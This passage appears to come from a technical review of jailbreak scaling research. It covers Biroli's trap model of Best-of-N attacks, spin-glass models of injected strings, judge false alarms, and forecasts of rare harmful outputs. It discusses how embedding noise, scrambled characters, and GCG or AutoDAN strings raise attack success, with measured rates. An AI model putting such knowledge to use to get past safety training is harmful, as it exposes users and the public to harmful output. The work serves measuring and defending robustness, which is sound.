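The measured exponent rises throughout, which is strong evidence against a power law with a fixed exponent over this range. It also rises more slowly than the formula predicts. Approximating E by a bell curve explains part of this gap, because the exact distribution has a slightly heavier upper tail, but the effect seems too small to explain all of it. The fit was better with labels from a stricter judge, HarmBench's classifier. With those labels, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.65 between 30 and 3,000 attempts, and the fitted model gave 0.13 to 0.63.

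The spread of the barriers matters as much as their mean. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has an average barrier of 3.07, only 1.3 lower than the 7B model's, but a spread of just 0.55. The formula predicts that 3% of its requests will remain unbroken after 100 attempts, compared with 37% for the 7B model.

### Forecasting 10,000 alterations

Biroli, a physicist at the University of Chicago and the paper's only author, tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen2.5, one Llama 3.1 and one Gemma 2. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Most alterations added random noise to the request's embeddings, the numbers that represent its words inside the model. An attacker can't make such changes through a chat window, though one control experiment scrambled the request's characters instead, as Hughes and colleagues had done.

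The main data cover 400 requests for each of the two instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 100 alterations per request and 300 answers to each alteration. The other three models had 100 requests, with 40 alterations per request and 20 to 32 answers to each alteration. For the two Qwen models, Biroli then ran a separate attack with 10,000 new alterations and one answer to each, and compared the outcome with forecasts from the first 100 alterations.

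The alternatives to the trap model were the Beta law of Feng and colleagues and a plain power law. Each entry below is the typical factor by which the forecast of survival was wrong between 100 and 10,000 attempts, so a perfect forecast would have a factor of 1. The two judges are Granite Guardian, which is lenient, and HarmBench's classifier.

| Model and judge | Trap model | Beta law | Power law |
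|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, Granite | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
| Qwen 7B, Granite | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen 7B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The trap model did best in all six cases, and it also carried over to new requests. When Biroli fitted it to a random half of the requests and forecast the other half, its forecasts under the stricter labels were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the Beta law. On 200 requests from HarmBench, with Granite as the judge, the factors were about 1.3 for the trap model, 1.5 for the Beta law and 6 for the power law.

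To forecast from 100 alterations, the trap model used 300 answers to each one, or 30,000 answers per request. That is three times as many as in the attack it was forecasting. The fitting method also made a large difference to the errors. The current analysis keeps requests with fewer than three jailbreaks and treats their barriers as too high to measure. An earlier version dropped these requests, and its errors were larger in every case. For the 7B model with both judges required to agree, its typical error was a factor of 1.67, worse than either competitor's.

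More importantly, these forecasts hardly test the assumption of traps. With one answer per alteration, the random part affects the curve only through its average, so a bell curve of barriers would have given much the same forecast without an underlying landscape. The results do favor a bell curve over the Beta distribution as a description of how requests differ.

Repeated answers to the same alteration are more informative, because there the shape of the random part does matter. For up to 100 alterations with up to 100 answers each, the model's five shared parameters reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for separate fits to every request, which use 800 parameters. Even here, other distributions of η might have fit as well.

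### Temperature

Temperature provides a better test because the formula divides only η by temperature and leaves α unchanged. An altered request with α = 2 and η = 3 has a barrier of 5 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 its barrier is 2 + 3/0.5 = 8, and it succeeds about once in 3,000 tries. The plain Arrhenius law divides the whole barrier by temperature, which gives a barrier of 10 and about one success in 22,000 tries. At temperature 1.5 the barrier is 4 under the formula and 3.3 under plain Arrhenius. Plain Arrhenius therefore predicts a larger effect whether the temperature rises or falls.

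Biroli repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, with 100 requests and the same alterations as at temperature 1. Predictions from the temperature 1 data had 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than the plain Arrhenius law. This comparison is a weak test, since any formula in which part of the barrier does not depend on temperature would probably be more accurate than that law. Fitting each temperature separately gave stronger support, because the average of α stayed flat while the random part, measured in units of T, changed as 1/T, as the formula requires.

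Averaging over alterations further weakens the effect of lowering the temperature. For a typical request to the 3B model, the formula gives an average success rate of 4.7% at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0.5. The plain Arrhenius law, applied to every alteration, would give 0.45% at the lower temperature. An attacker at low temperature still finds the alterations with hardly any ridge, so lowering the temperature protects less than the formula's exponential suggests.

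The formula breaks down at temperature 0, where it predicts that no alteration with a positive η ever succeeds. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack still worked at temperature 0 on every model they tried, in one case almost as well as at temperature 1. When they resent successful text prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46% of the answers were harmful at temperature 1 and 52% at temperature 0. At temperature 0, each prompt tended to work nearly every time or not at all. For some alterations, then, the harmful answer is the model's most likely answer and there is no ridge to cross, a case the formula does not cover. These were different models and alterations, but the result suggests that the formula is an approximation for middling temperatures.

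It may also be specific to random alterations. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of LAA, an attack that searches at random for effective tokens, rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. Another attack, PAIR, showed no clear trend. Larsen found that full compliance with unaltered requests was lowest at temperature 1. This also doesn't fit the trap formula, in which a higher temperature can never lower the chance of success.

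### Reading the barrier from the activations

If the alteration determines the height of the ridge, that height should be detectable before the model starts writing. Biroli tested this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations at the end of the altered request. He trained it to predict how much better or worse an alteration does than others of the same request. On requests held out from training, the probe explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of the success rate for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In other runs, it explained 70% for the 7B model and 76% for Llama.

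The probe explained none of the variation at the embeddings, before the model has processed the text, and did best 80% to 95% of the way through the network. So it doesn't simply detect which words an alteration has damaged. For Gemma, it explained only 19% of the variation. According to the fitted parameters, most of Gemma's barrier is the fixed part, which leaves less variation to detect, and much of what remained was sampling noise from having only 32 answers per alteration.

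This is good evidence that much of what determines an attempt's success is fixed before the answer begins, but weaker evidence for a ridge. A language model computes its word probabilities from its activations, so those activations must contain whatever makes one alteration more successful than another. It is informative that a simple weighted sum of the activations recovers so much of this information, but the same could be true of a model with no basins.

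Biroli also looked for the basins, using a second readout trained on the judge's labels. It separated harmful answers from safe ones, and its values formed two clear groups. But a readout trained to tell two sets of answers apart tends to produce two groups, especially when the analysis gives both sets equal weight, as this one did. The groups show that the model represents harmful and safe answers differently, but not that a state between them would be drawn back to one side or the other.

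The trap model also assumes that a single flat surface divides safe from unsafe, so that one direction is enough to describe the crossing. Biroli cites *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) in support, but that paper found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their cosine similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on behavior. One direction is a workable simplification, but the boundary of refusal probably has more structure than the trap model assumes.

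### Interventions with an awkward result

The probe's reading might track a cause of harmful answers without being a cause itself, so Biroli also intervened on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 30 requests with four alterations each. In one experiment, small changes to the noise moved the reading by about one standard deviation across ordinary alterations, while keeping the noise exactly as likely to arise by chance as the original. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.6% to 16.4% when the reading moved toward a lower ridge and fell to 2.2% when it moved the other way. Changes up to four times as large in a random direction made almost no difference.

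A shift of one standard deviation changed the logarithm of the success probability by 0.93, close to the 1.03 implied by the earlier correlation. The results exclude the cases, between 3 and 6 of 120 in each condition, in which the change put the model into an abnormal internal state. Granite labeled most answers from that state harmful, while HarmBench's classifier labeled almost none of them harmful. Including these cases eliminates the decrease in the average rate but not the increase.

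The same experiment tests the temperature law again, and the law fits less well this time. If the change acts on η alone, its effect on the logarithm of the success probability should be proportional to 1/T. Given an effect of 0.93 at temperature 1, it should be 1.86 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at 1.5. The measured effects were 1.25 and 0.75, so they shrink as the temperature rises, but only about half as steeply as predicted. What the probe measures therefore can't be purely the energetic ridge of the theory.

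In the other experiment, Biroli kept the request unchanged and pushed the activations directly along the probe's direction. Large pushes, about half the usual size of the activations, raised the share of harmful answers from 6.1% to 15.6% or lowered it to 2.5%, while random pushes of the same size had little effect. But a push as large as the natural variation between alterations changed the logarithm of the success probability by only 0.03, about a thirtieth of what the correlation implied. Biroli concludes that alterations do not change the outcome in the same way as these direct pushes.

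A likely explanation is that directions that detect a concept well are often poor for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two uses in three models for truthfulness and sentiment. In every case, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed it. They differed because a good detector gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, and it can use features that merely accompany the concept. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

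On this interpretation, an alteration changes many things inside the model at once. The probe's reading reflects those changes, but shifting the reading directly does not reproduce them. Sadeghi and Becker did not study refusal, so we don't know whether the mismatch is large enough to account for a factor of thirty. Either way, the result is a problem for the literal trap model, in which the probe's direction is the coordinate along which the ridge rises and falls.

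### A barrier that belongs to the attack as well

The height of the fitted barriers depends on the attack. Biroli attacked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with noise of different strengths and with scrambled characters, using the same 100 requests and the same judge.

| Alteration | Median success per attempt | Mean barrier | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.024 | 0.1% | 6.77 | 1.60 |
| Noise of 0.030 | 0.5% | 5.02 | 1.37 |
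| Noise of 0.038 | 2.9% | 3.41 | 0.83 |
| Noise of 0.048 | 4.4% | 3.01 | 0.50 |
| Noise of 0.076 | 3.9% | 3.18 | 0.55 |
| Scrambled characters | 1.2% | 4.27 | 1.25 |

Doubling the noise from 0.024 to 0.048 lowers the average barrier by 3.8, which corresponds to about 43 times fewer attempts. This is roughly the gap that the same paper reports between Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training. Above 0.048, extra noise doesn't help the attacker, because it destroys too much of the request and the answers lose coherence.

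The average α also changes, falling from 5.00 at the weakest noise to 1.66 at a strength of 0.048, although the theory describes α as the request's baseline safety, which the alterations should not affect. Stronger noise seems to reshape the landscape as well as move the crossing point. The trap model's general form held for both kinds of alteration, but its parameters describe a pairing of target model and attack. Biroli says this too, and did not test alterations that change the meaning of the request, such as paraphrases.

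This makes comparisons between models difficult. Biroli chose a noise strength for each model so that the median success rate would be between 1% and 5%. Small changes in strength can have a large effect. For Llama, the median rate was zero at a strength of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. Because the calibration makes the models' barriers more similar, the fitted averages can't be used to rank the models by safety.

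The same caution applies to the finding that models resist attacks in different ways. Gemma's barrier is almost entirely fixed (a fixed part of 2.68 and a typical average ridge of 0.4), while Llama's is mostly random (a fixed part of 0.47 and a typical average ridge of 7.2). The contrast is large and may well be real, but it would be more convincing if the split stayed the same at other noise strengths. Biroli checked this only for the small Qwen model, and the split changed.

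### Basins without observed escapes

The trap model describes a crossing from one basin to another, but none of the experiments recorded a crossing. They measured how many answers were harmful, the activations at the end of the request, and the average activations over finished answers. None followed a single answer as it was being written to see whether it stayed on the safe side for a while before approaching and crossing the boundary, or headed for compliance from the first word. The probe's success suggests that the second possibility accounts for at least part of the variation.

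Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan also model jailbreaks using the physics of glasses, but they define the energy landscape over the generated tokens. According to the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, survival under that model follows a power law for weak attacks, with an additional exponential decline for strong ones. Two quite different microscopic models can therefore produce plausible attack curves.

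Research on neural network training suggests what direct evidence would look like. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studied a small network that gets stuck in a poor solution during training and later leaves it. The researchers could calculate the landscape and see the barrier between the two states. They measured escape times at different noise levels, and the logarithm of the escape time followed the Arrhenius law closely (R² = 0.991). But the barrier inferred from these times was 0.15, about 50 times the lowest barrier they had found in the landscape. They attribute the difference to the system's many other dimensions. A good Arrhenius fit can therefore give a barrier height far from that of any barrier visible in the landscape.

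A comparable study of jailbreaks would have to record activations token by token and test for recovery within a single answer. The open models that Biroli used are small enough for that. Outsiders would find it harder to test whether the same parameters, or even the same form of the law, would describe a frontier model, because adding noise to embeddings and reading activations both require access to the model's internals.

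## Very large attack budgets: power law, exponential decay or measurement error

A forecast for 100,000 or a million attempts depends heavily on how survival falls at large numbers of attempts. Suppose 5% of requests have survived 1,000 attempts. If survival keeps falling as a power law with an exponent of 0.4, about 0.3% of requests will survive a million attempts. If survival instead falls exponentially, with each attempt removing 0.1% of the remaining requests, it will reach 0.3% before attempt 4,000.

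Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan find both power-law and exponential decline, depending on the attack. Biroli thinks the exponential decline results from testing on a limited number of requests. Mistakes by the judge can also produce it.

### A ceiling on the barriers

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, writing for the Kempner Institute, describe attacks in which the attacker sends the same text N times and succeeds if any answer is unsafe. The text is either the request alone or the request with an injected string that a program has tuned to make the model comply. The two programs they used were GCG, which tunes the string using the target model's gradients, and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm.

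Without a string, or with a weak one, survival fell roughly as a power law. With a stronger string, an exponential factor appeared:

survival ≈ C · N^(−ν) · exp(−μN)

Halder and colleagues report similar trends in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, for both kinds of string and on both AdvBench and HarmBench.

They also proved a theorem about when each kind of decline occurs. Let P be the probability that a single answer to a given request is safe. All N answers are safe with probability P^N, and survival on the benchmark is the average of P^N over requests. For large N, this average depends mainly on the safest requests. Let exp(−μ) be the highest value that P can approach. The theorem assumes that the share of requests whose P is within a small relative distance ε of this value is close to c · ε^ν.

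A request at distance ε survives with probability exp(−μN) · (1 − ε)^N, so only requests with ε below roughly 1/N contribute much. Their share is about c · N^(−ν), which is where the power law comes from. The exact result for large N is

survival ≈ c · Γ(ν + 1) · N^(−ν) · exp(−μN)

If μ is zero, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, and the formula reduces to the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues, with ν in place of b. If μ is positive, every request has a chance of at least 1 − exp(−μ) of producing a harmful answer on each attempt. For small μ, this minimum is about μ, so no barrier can be higher than about −ln μ, which is 4.6 when μ is 0.01. On logarithmic axes, the curve has a steepness of ν + μN. With ν = 0.4 and μ = 0.01, after 40 attempts the exponential part adds more to the steepness than the power law does.

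Schaeffer and colleagues had already worked out an example in which success probabilities have a positive minimum a. They found that survival falls in proportion to (1 − a)^N / N, which is the theorem with ν = 1. Halder and colleagues add the general form and the claim that a strong injected string creates such a minimum.

The conclusion depends on the assumption about the safest requests, which some plausible distributions don't satisfy. If barriers follow a bell curve, as in Biroli's model, they can be arbitrarily high, but very high barriers are rarer than under any power law in ε. Survival then falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential.

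The shape of the curve also differed between models. Under attack with injected strings, the curve for an OpenAI model that Halder and colleagues list as GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law, while the curve for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply downward. They infer that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the safety training. However, the strings may have been less effective against the OpenAI model. GCG needs access to a model's weights, so an attacker has to tune a string on another model before using it on a closed one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that transferred GCG strings broke Qwen3-8B on only 15% of requests within ten steps, compared with 31% to 100% for models that GCG attacked directly.

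### A toy language with unsafe clusters

Halder and colleagues built a theoretical model based on a spin glass to explain why a string might create a ceiling. A spin glass is a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms, at random, have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point in opposite ways. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy, so the energy landscape has many separate valleys of similar depth.

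In the toy language model, an answer is a string of symbols, each +1 or −1. The request sets a random weight for every group of p symbols, and these weights determine the energy of each answer. Low energy represents coherent text. The model samples an answer with probability proportional to exp(−β · energy), where β is the inverse temperature. When β is large, nearly all of the probability falls on separate clusters of similar answers. The clusters form a tree, and answers on nearby branches share more symbols than answers on distant ones.

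A "teacher" version of the model determines which answers count as unsafe. It orders the clusters, favoring those with more probability, and labels the first m unsafe. A "student" version represents the model under attack. It has the same energy landscape plus a field, an extra term that lowers the energy of answers close to the centers of the unsafe clusters. The labels stay the same, but probability shifts toward the unsafe clusters. In a weak field, μ is zero because some requests still have almost all their probability in safe clusters. A strong field makes μ positive by giving every request some minimum probability of an unsafe answer.

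Halder and colleagues derived this change from power law to exponential mathematically, but only for the toy model. The link to real language models is an analogy, which assumes that a request acts like a set of random weights, that real answers fall into clusters of this kind, and that a longer injected string acts like a stronger field. The toy model also produces all its symbols at once, and its clusters are classed as unsafe by their place in the ordering rather than by the meaning of their answers. Halder and colleagues fairly describe the behavior of real models as "qualitatively consistent" with the theory.

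The toy model also does not include escape from a metastable state. It draws each answer directly from the equilibrium distribution, so the chance of a jailbreak depends on how much probability the unsafe clusters have, not on the height of a barrier between them and the safe ones. Even if further experiments confirmed the exponential factor, they would support the view that attacks shift probability between kinds of answers, but would not show that refusal is metastable.

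### When one request makes up the whole tail

Biroli's explanation needs no change in the model's behavior. A benchmark contains a finite number of requests, so its survival curve is a sum of finitely many exponentials. Eventually only the term for the hardest request is left. If that request has success probability q_min, survival on a benchmark of R requests becomes

survival ≈ (1 − q_min)^N / R

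At very large budgets, the decay becomes purely exponential, whatever the distribution of barriers. The change happens at a budget of around 1/q_min, where q_min is the chance that a single attempt breaks the hardest request. By then, the attack has probably broken even that request.

To see this in data, Biroli had to measure survival far below 1 in 400 with only 400 requests. He counted how many of the 10,000 altered versions of each request had succeeded, then calculated the chance that N versions chosen at random had all failed. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with Granite as the judge, even the hardest request had about 90 successes, which puts the crossover at 111 attempts. Well beyond that point, the local exponent rose from about 2 to about 100, as expected when a single exponential dominates.

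The fitted bell curve predicts this crossover fairly well. The highest of 400 draws from a bell curve is typically about three spreads above the mean, so with a mean barrier of 3.07 and a spread of 0.55, the hardest request should have a barrier of about 4.7. This gives a crossover near 110 attempts. With labels from HarmBench's classifier, the same estimate gives about 20,000 attempts, and no crossover appeared within the 10,000 attempts Biroli made.

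Biroli also tested the explanation by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset's survival followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated, then decayed exponentially. This crossover came later in larger subsets. If the model had a maximum barrier height, the crossover would settle at a fixed budget once subsets were large enough to include requests near that maximum.

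For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no single request accounted for more than half of the survival up to 5,000 attempts, but the local exponent still rose throughout. The bend in the curve is therefore not just an effect of the hardest request. It also does not have the shape of an exponential correction, which would give a local exponent of the form ν + μN. The table compares the measured exponents with a curve of this form that matches them at both ends.

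| Attempts | Measured exponent | Power law with exponential factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

An exponential factor would leave the exponent almost unchanged at first and then raise it quickly. The measured exponent rises by similar steps each time the budget triples, which fits a bell-curve distribution of barriers much better. This result doesn't contradict the claim about injected strings, because Biroli used none.

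### Whether this also explains the injected strings

Biroli's trap model does not cover attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which build each new string from the results of earlier ones. But his argument about finite benchmarks requires only independent attempts and a fixed success probability for each request, so it applies when a finished string is sent many times. Survival under injected strings must therefore eventually decay exponentially on any finite benchmark where every request can succeed.

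It is less clear whether this happened within the budgets Halder and colleagues used, but it could explain the pattern they found. Suppose the hardest request in a benchmark has a barrier of 10 without a string, which puts the crossover to exponential decay at about 22,000 attempts. A string that lowers every barrier by 5 would move the crossover to about 150. An experiment with 1,000 attempts would then show a clear exponential part only with the string, even though the string had created no ceiling. The same reasoning could explain the contrast between the two models, since a stronger model's hardest requests would dominate the curve only beyond the tested range.

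Halder and colleagues also plotted how Llama 3.2 3B's probability of a safe answer varies between requests, and the upper edge of this distribution moved when they added GCG strings. This is more direct evidence than the curve, but it has the same weakness. In any finite set of requests, the upper edge is the safest request's probability of a safe answer. If that request can ever get an unsafe answer, μ must be positive, so fitting a positive μ does not show that a larger set would have the same edge.

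None of this rules out a real ceiling. A string that gives every request at least a small chance of success would create one, and such a string is plausible for a small model. The fast decline for Llama 3 8B in the original Best-of-N data fits a ceiling, but with only 159 requests it also fits Biroli's explanation.

### False alarms as a source of exponential decay

A judge that sometimes flags harmless answers as harmful produces exponential decay by itself. If it wrongly flags a fraction ε of harmless answers, a request that the model would never comply with still counts as refused after N attempts with probability (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.003, that probability is only 5% after 1,000 attempts. A ceiling on the barriers would produce the same decay, with μ ≈ ε, but here the judge's errors cause it.

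Missed jailbreaks shift the whole curve toward larger budgets without changing its shape, provided the judge catches the same fraction r of harmful answers to every request. Each barrier then appears higher by −ln r. Gao (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that a classifier trained for the task caught 97% of harmful answers, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. At 6%, every barrier appears 2.8 higher, and the model appears to withstand about 17 times as many attempts.

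Biroli had two judges label the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so any difference between their results comes from the labels. The first four rows of the table below come from those answers or the fits to them, and the last two come from the separate run of 10,000 alterations per request.

| | Granite | HarmBench's classifier | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
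| Mean barrier | 3.07 | 6.53 | 7.56 |
| Spread of barriers | 0.55 | 1.16 | 1.40 |
| Requests with no success | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Requests with no success in 10,000 attempts | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| Flagged answers that were harmful, by human audit | 14% | 79% | 88% |

The two judges' mean barriers differ by 3.46, which corresponds to a factor of about 32 in the number of attempts, so barrier heights from studies with different judges are not comparable.

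For the human audit in the last row, Biroli labeled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. The audit left out 37 answers that were too hard to classify. For the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, and these false alarms account for nearly all of their apparent jailbreaks.

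The crossover at 111 attempts therefore results mostly from judge error. The request that dominates the end of the curve is the one on which Granite gives the fewest false alarms, and it may be much harder to jailbreak than its score suggests. Biroli agrees that the judge determines the lowest measurable success rate there. The argument about finite benchmarks is still mathematically correct, but its clearest demonstration, including the test on subsets, used the same Granite labels.

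A simple statistical correction would not have revealed the problem. When Biroli added a single false-alarm rate for all requests to the fit, the best value was about 0.003, and the mean and spread of the barriers hardly changed. The false alarms were concentrated on particular requests, which a single rate can't represent. A judge's average precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is also little help, because on a request that almost never succeeds, nearly every flag is a false alarm, even if the judge does well on the rest of the benchmark.

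The audit also found harmful answers that the judges had missed. Of 96 answers that both judges had passed as safe, 3 were harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million answers that both judges passed, they would have missed roughly 120,000 jailbreaks, about four times the estimated number of harmful answers that at least one judge caught. Three answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but missed jailbreaks could have made the stricter barriers in the table too high.

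*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found similar problems in a larger audit, with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models. Under attack, judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the result may not apply to ordinary refusals. But Best-of-N attacks produce this kind of sample, because they stop at the first flagged answer and each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. Correcting for the judge's precision considerably lowered the success rate of Best-of-N.

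The same study found that attacks can distort a model's answers in ways that make judges less reliable. An injected string might therefore raise the false-alarm rate, which would raise the fitted μ. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as their judge, so judge error could also account for some of their exponential factor.

### Computing power instead of attempts

Counting attempts understates the computation needed for an attack with an injected string, because N includes only the answers drawn after a program has found the string. Each step of GCG tests 128 candidate strings. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured attacks in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reaching a 50% success rate took an average of 400 trillion operations per request with GCG, 39 trillion when another model rewrote the prompts and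 23 trillion with fixed templates. An attacker with little compute gains little from an exponential decline in survival if finding the string uses most of that compute.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also compared attacks by the computing power they used. They covered four types, based on optimization, self-refinement, repeated sampling and genetic algorithms. Attacks that rewrote the prompt tended to be more efficient than those that optimized a string. To describe how success grew with computing power c, they fitted a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

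success = a · (1 − exp(−c/c₀))

The curve rises quickly and then levels off at a. This adds a third possibility for very large budgets, in which attacks on some harmful requests never succeed. But a good fit over a limited range of budgets is weak evidence for a plateau, because a power law plotted on linear axes can also seem to flatten out below 100%, even though the attack would eventually succeed on every request. In self-refinement attacks, each attempt depends on the one before, so formulas that assume independent attempts don't apply.

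Wang and colleagues also found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms. Such differences could help explain why barriers are unequal, but they may partly result from how the judge labels responses. In Biroli's test on HarmBench requests, the average barrier ranged from 2.6 to 3.8 across six topics when Granite was the judge. With stricter labels, the differences between topics were no longer statistically significant.

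### Separating the explanations

The most useful experiment would be to attack one model with and without injected strings, using several thousand requests, and have people check the flagged answers to the hardest requests. A ceiling in the model, too few requests and wrongly flagged answers would then each produce different results.

| Change to the experiment | Ceiling in the model | Too few requests | False alarms |
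|---|---|---|---|
| More requests | Crossover settles at a fixed budget | Crossover keeps moving to larger budgets | Crossover settles if the false-alarm rate has a minimum |
| Human labels instead of a judge's | Crossover stays | Crossover stays | Crossover moves to a larger budget or disappears |
| Judge applied only to answers known to be harmless | No flags | No flags | Exponential decay at the same rate |

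Sending more requests would not distinguish a real ceiling from a steady false-alarm rate, because both produce a fixed crossover. Only checking the labels can do that. The answers for the last test should come from the same model with the same strings in place, because a judge that is reliable on ordinary refusals may be less reliable on distorted text.

Halder and colleagues could do some of this testing without new attacks by repeating Biroli's subset test on their existing counts for each request. If barriers under attack follow a bell curve with a spread of about 1.2, going from 25 requests to 400 should delay the crossover roughly threefold. They could also check how many requests account for the remaining survival when the curve turns exponential. If barriers have a real ceiling, many requests with similar barriers just below it would remain, whereas in Biroli's explanation one or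 two requests would account for nearly all the remaining survival.

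## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer may test a model on thousands of queries before release, but users then send it billions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behavior with a probability of one in a million appears thousands of times a day, even if nobody is trying to cause it.

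The simplest forecast multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). This works only if the test finds some failures. If a million queries produce none, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At 2.5 billion queries a day, that means anywhere from zero to 7,500 daily failures. A better forecast has to use information from the queries that did not fail.

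### From one rare probability to the worst of many

Large-deviation theory, which includes Cramér's theorem, describes how fast the probability of an unlikely outcome shrinks. Extreme-value theory describes the largest or smallest of many draws. Let S(x) be the probability that one draw exceeds x. The probability that none of n independent draws exceeds x is

(1 − S(x))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n · S(x))

This rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around the point where S(x) = 1/n, so the highest of n draws usually lies near that point. Finding it requires the tail S(x), which large-deviation theory can supply.

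Suppose a million people each toss a fair coin 100 times. By Cramér's theorem, the probability that a given person gets a fraction s of heads, for s below one half, is roughly exp(−100 · I(s)). If we set this equal to one in a million, we get I(s) ≈ 0.138, or about 24 heads for the person with the fewest heads. The exact answer is nearer 26 because the theorem omits some factors.

According to extreme-value theory, even when the tail is unknown, the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of only three types under fairly general conditions. One type, the Gumbel distribution, arises when the tail falls roughly exponentially, so ln S(x) is close to a straight line. A forecaster can then fit the line to the highest values in a small sample and extend it.

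### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies this to each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a single answer shows the harmful behavior. This probability measures a query's risk even when its answers in the test were harmless.

They convert p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, for high scores, the share of queries scoring above ψ follows

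ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. The forecast for the riskiest of n queries is the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n.

A query's barrier B is −ln p, so its score is −ln B. A straight line then means that the share of queries with a barrier below B is proportional to B^k, where k = −a, and that the lowest barrier among n queries shrinks as n^(−1/k). The lowest barriers matter here because the easiest queries cause most of the failures, whereas the power law in Best-of-N attacks came from the highest barriers.

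### A worked example

Suppose a developer measures 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. For simplicity, let the line pass through just these two points, treating them as the levels reached by one query in 1,000 and one in 100. Their barriers are 9.2 and 13.8, so a tenfold increase in queries divides the lowest barrier by 1.5. In the formula above, a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. Extending the line gives the following forecast.

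| Queries | Lowest barrier | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Averaging p over the fitted tail gives about 1.3 harmful answers per million queries, or about 3,300 a day at 2.5 billion daily messages. About 92% of these answers would come from queries riskier than any of the 1,000 tested.

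The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the top probability had been 3 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6% instead of 1.7%. If it had been 3 in 100,000, the forecast would be 0.3%. Fitting the line to ten points makes the forecast less dependent on any one of them, but a different set of 1,000 queries can still give quite a different line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

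Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 queries about each substance. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which saves computation because it requires no sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

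The line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Using 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the line's error in predictions for 10,000 queries from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The line came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so some of its misses must have been very large. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

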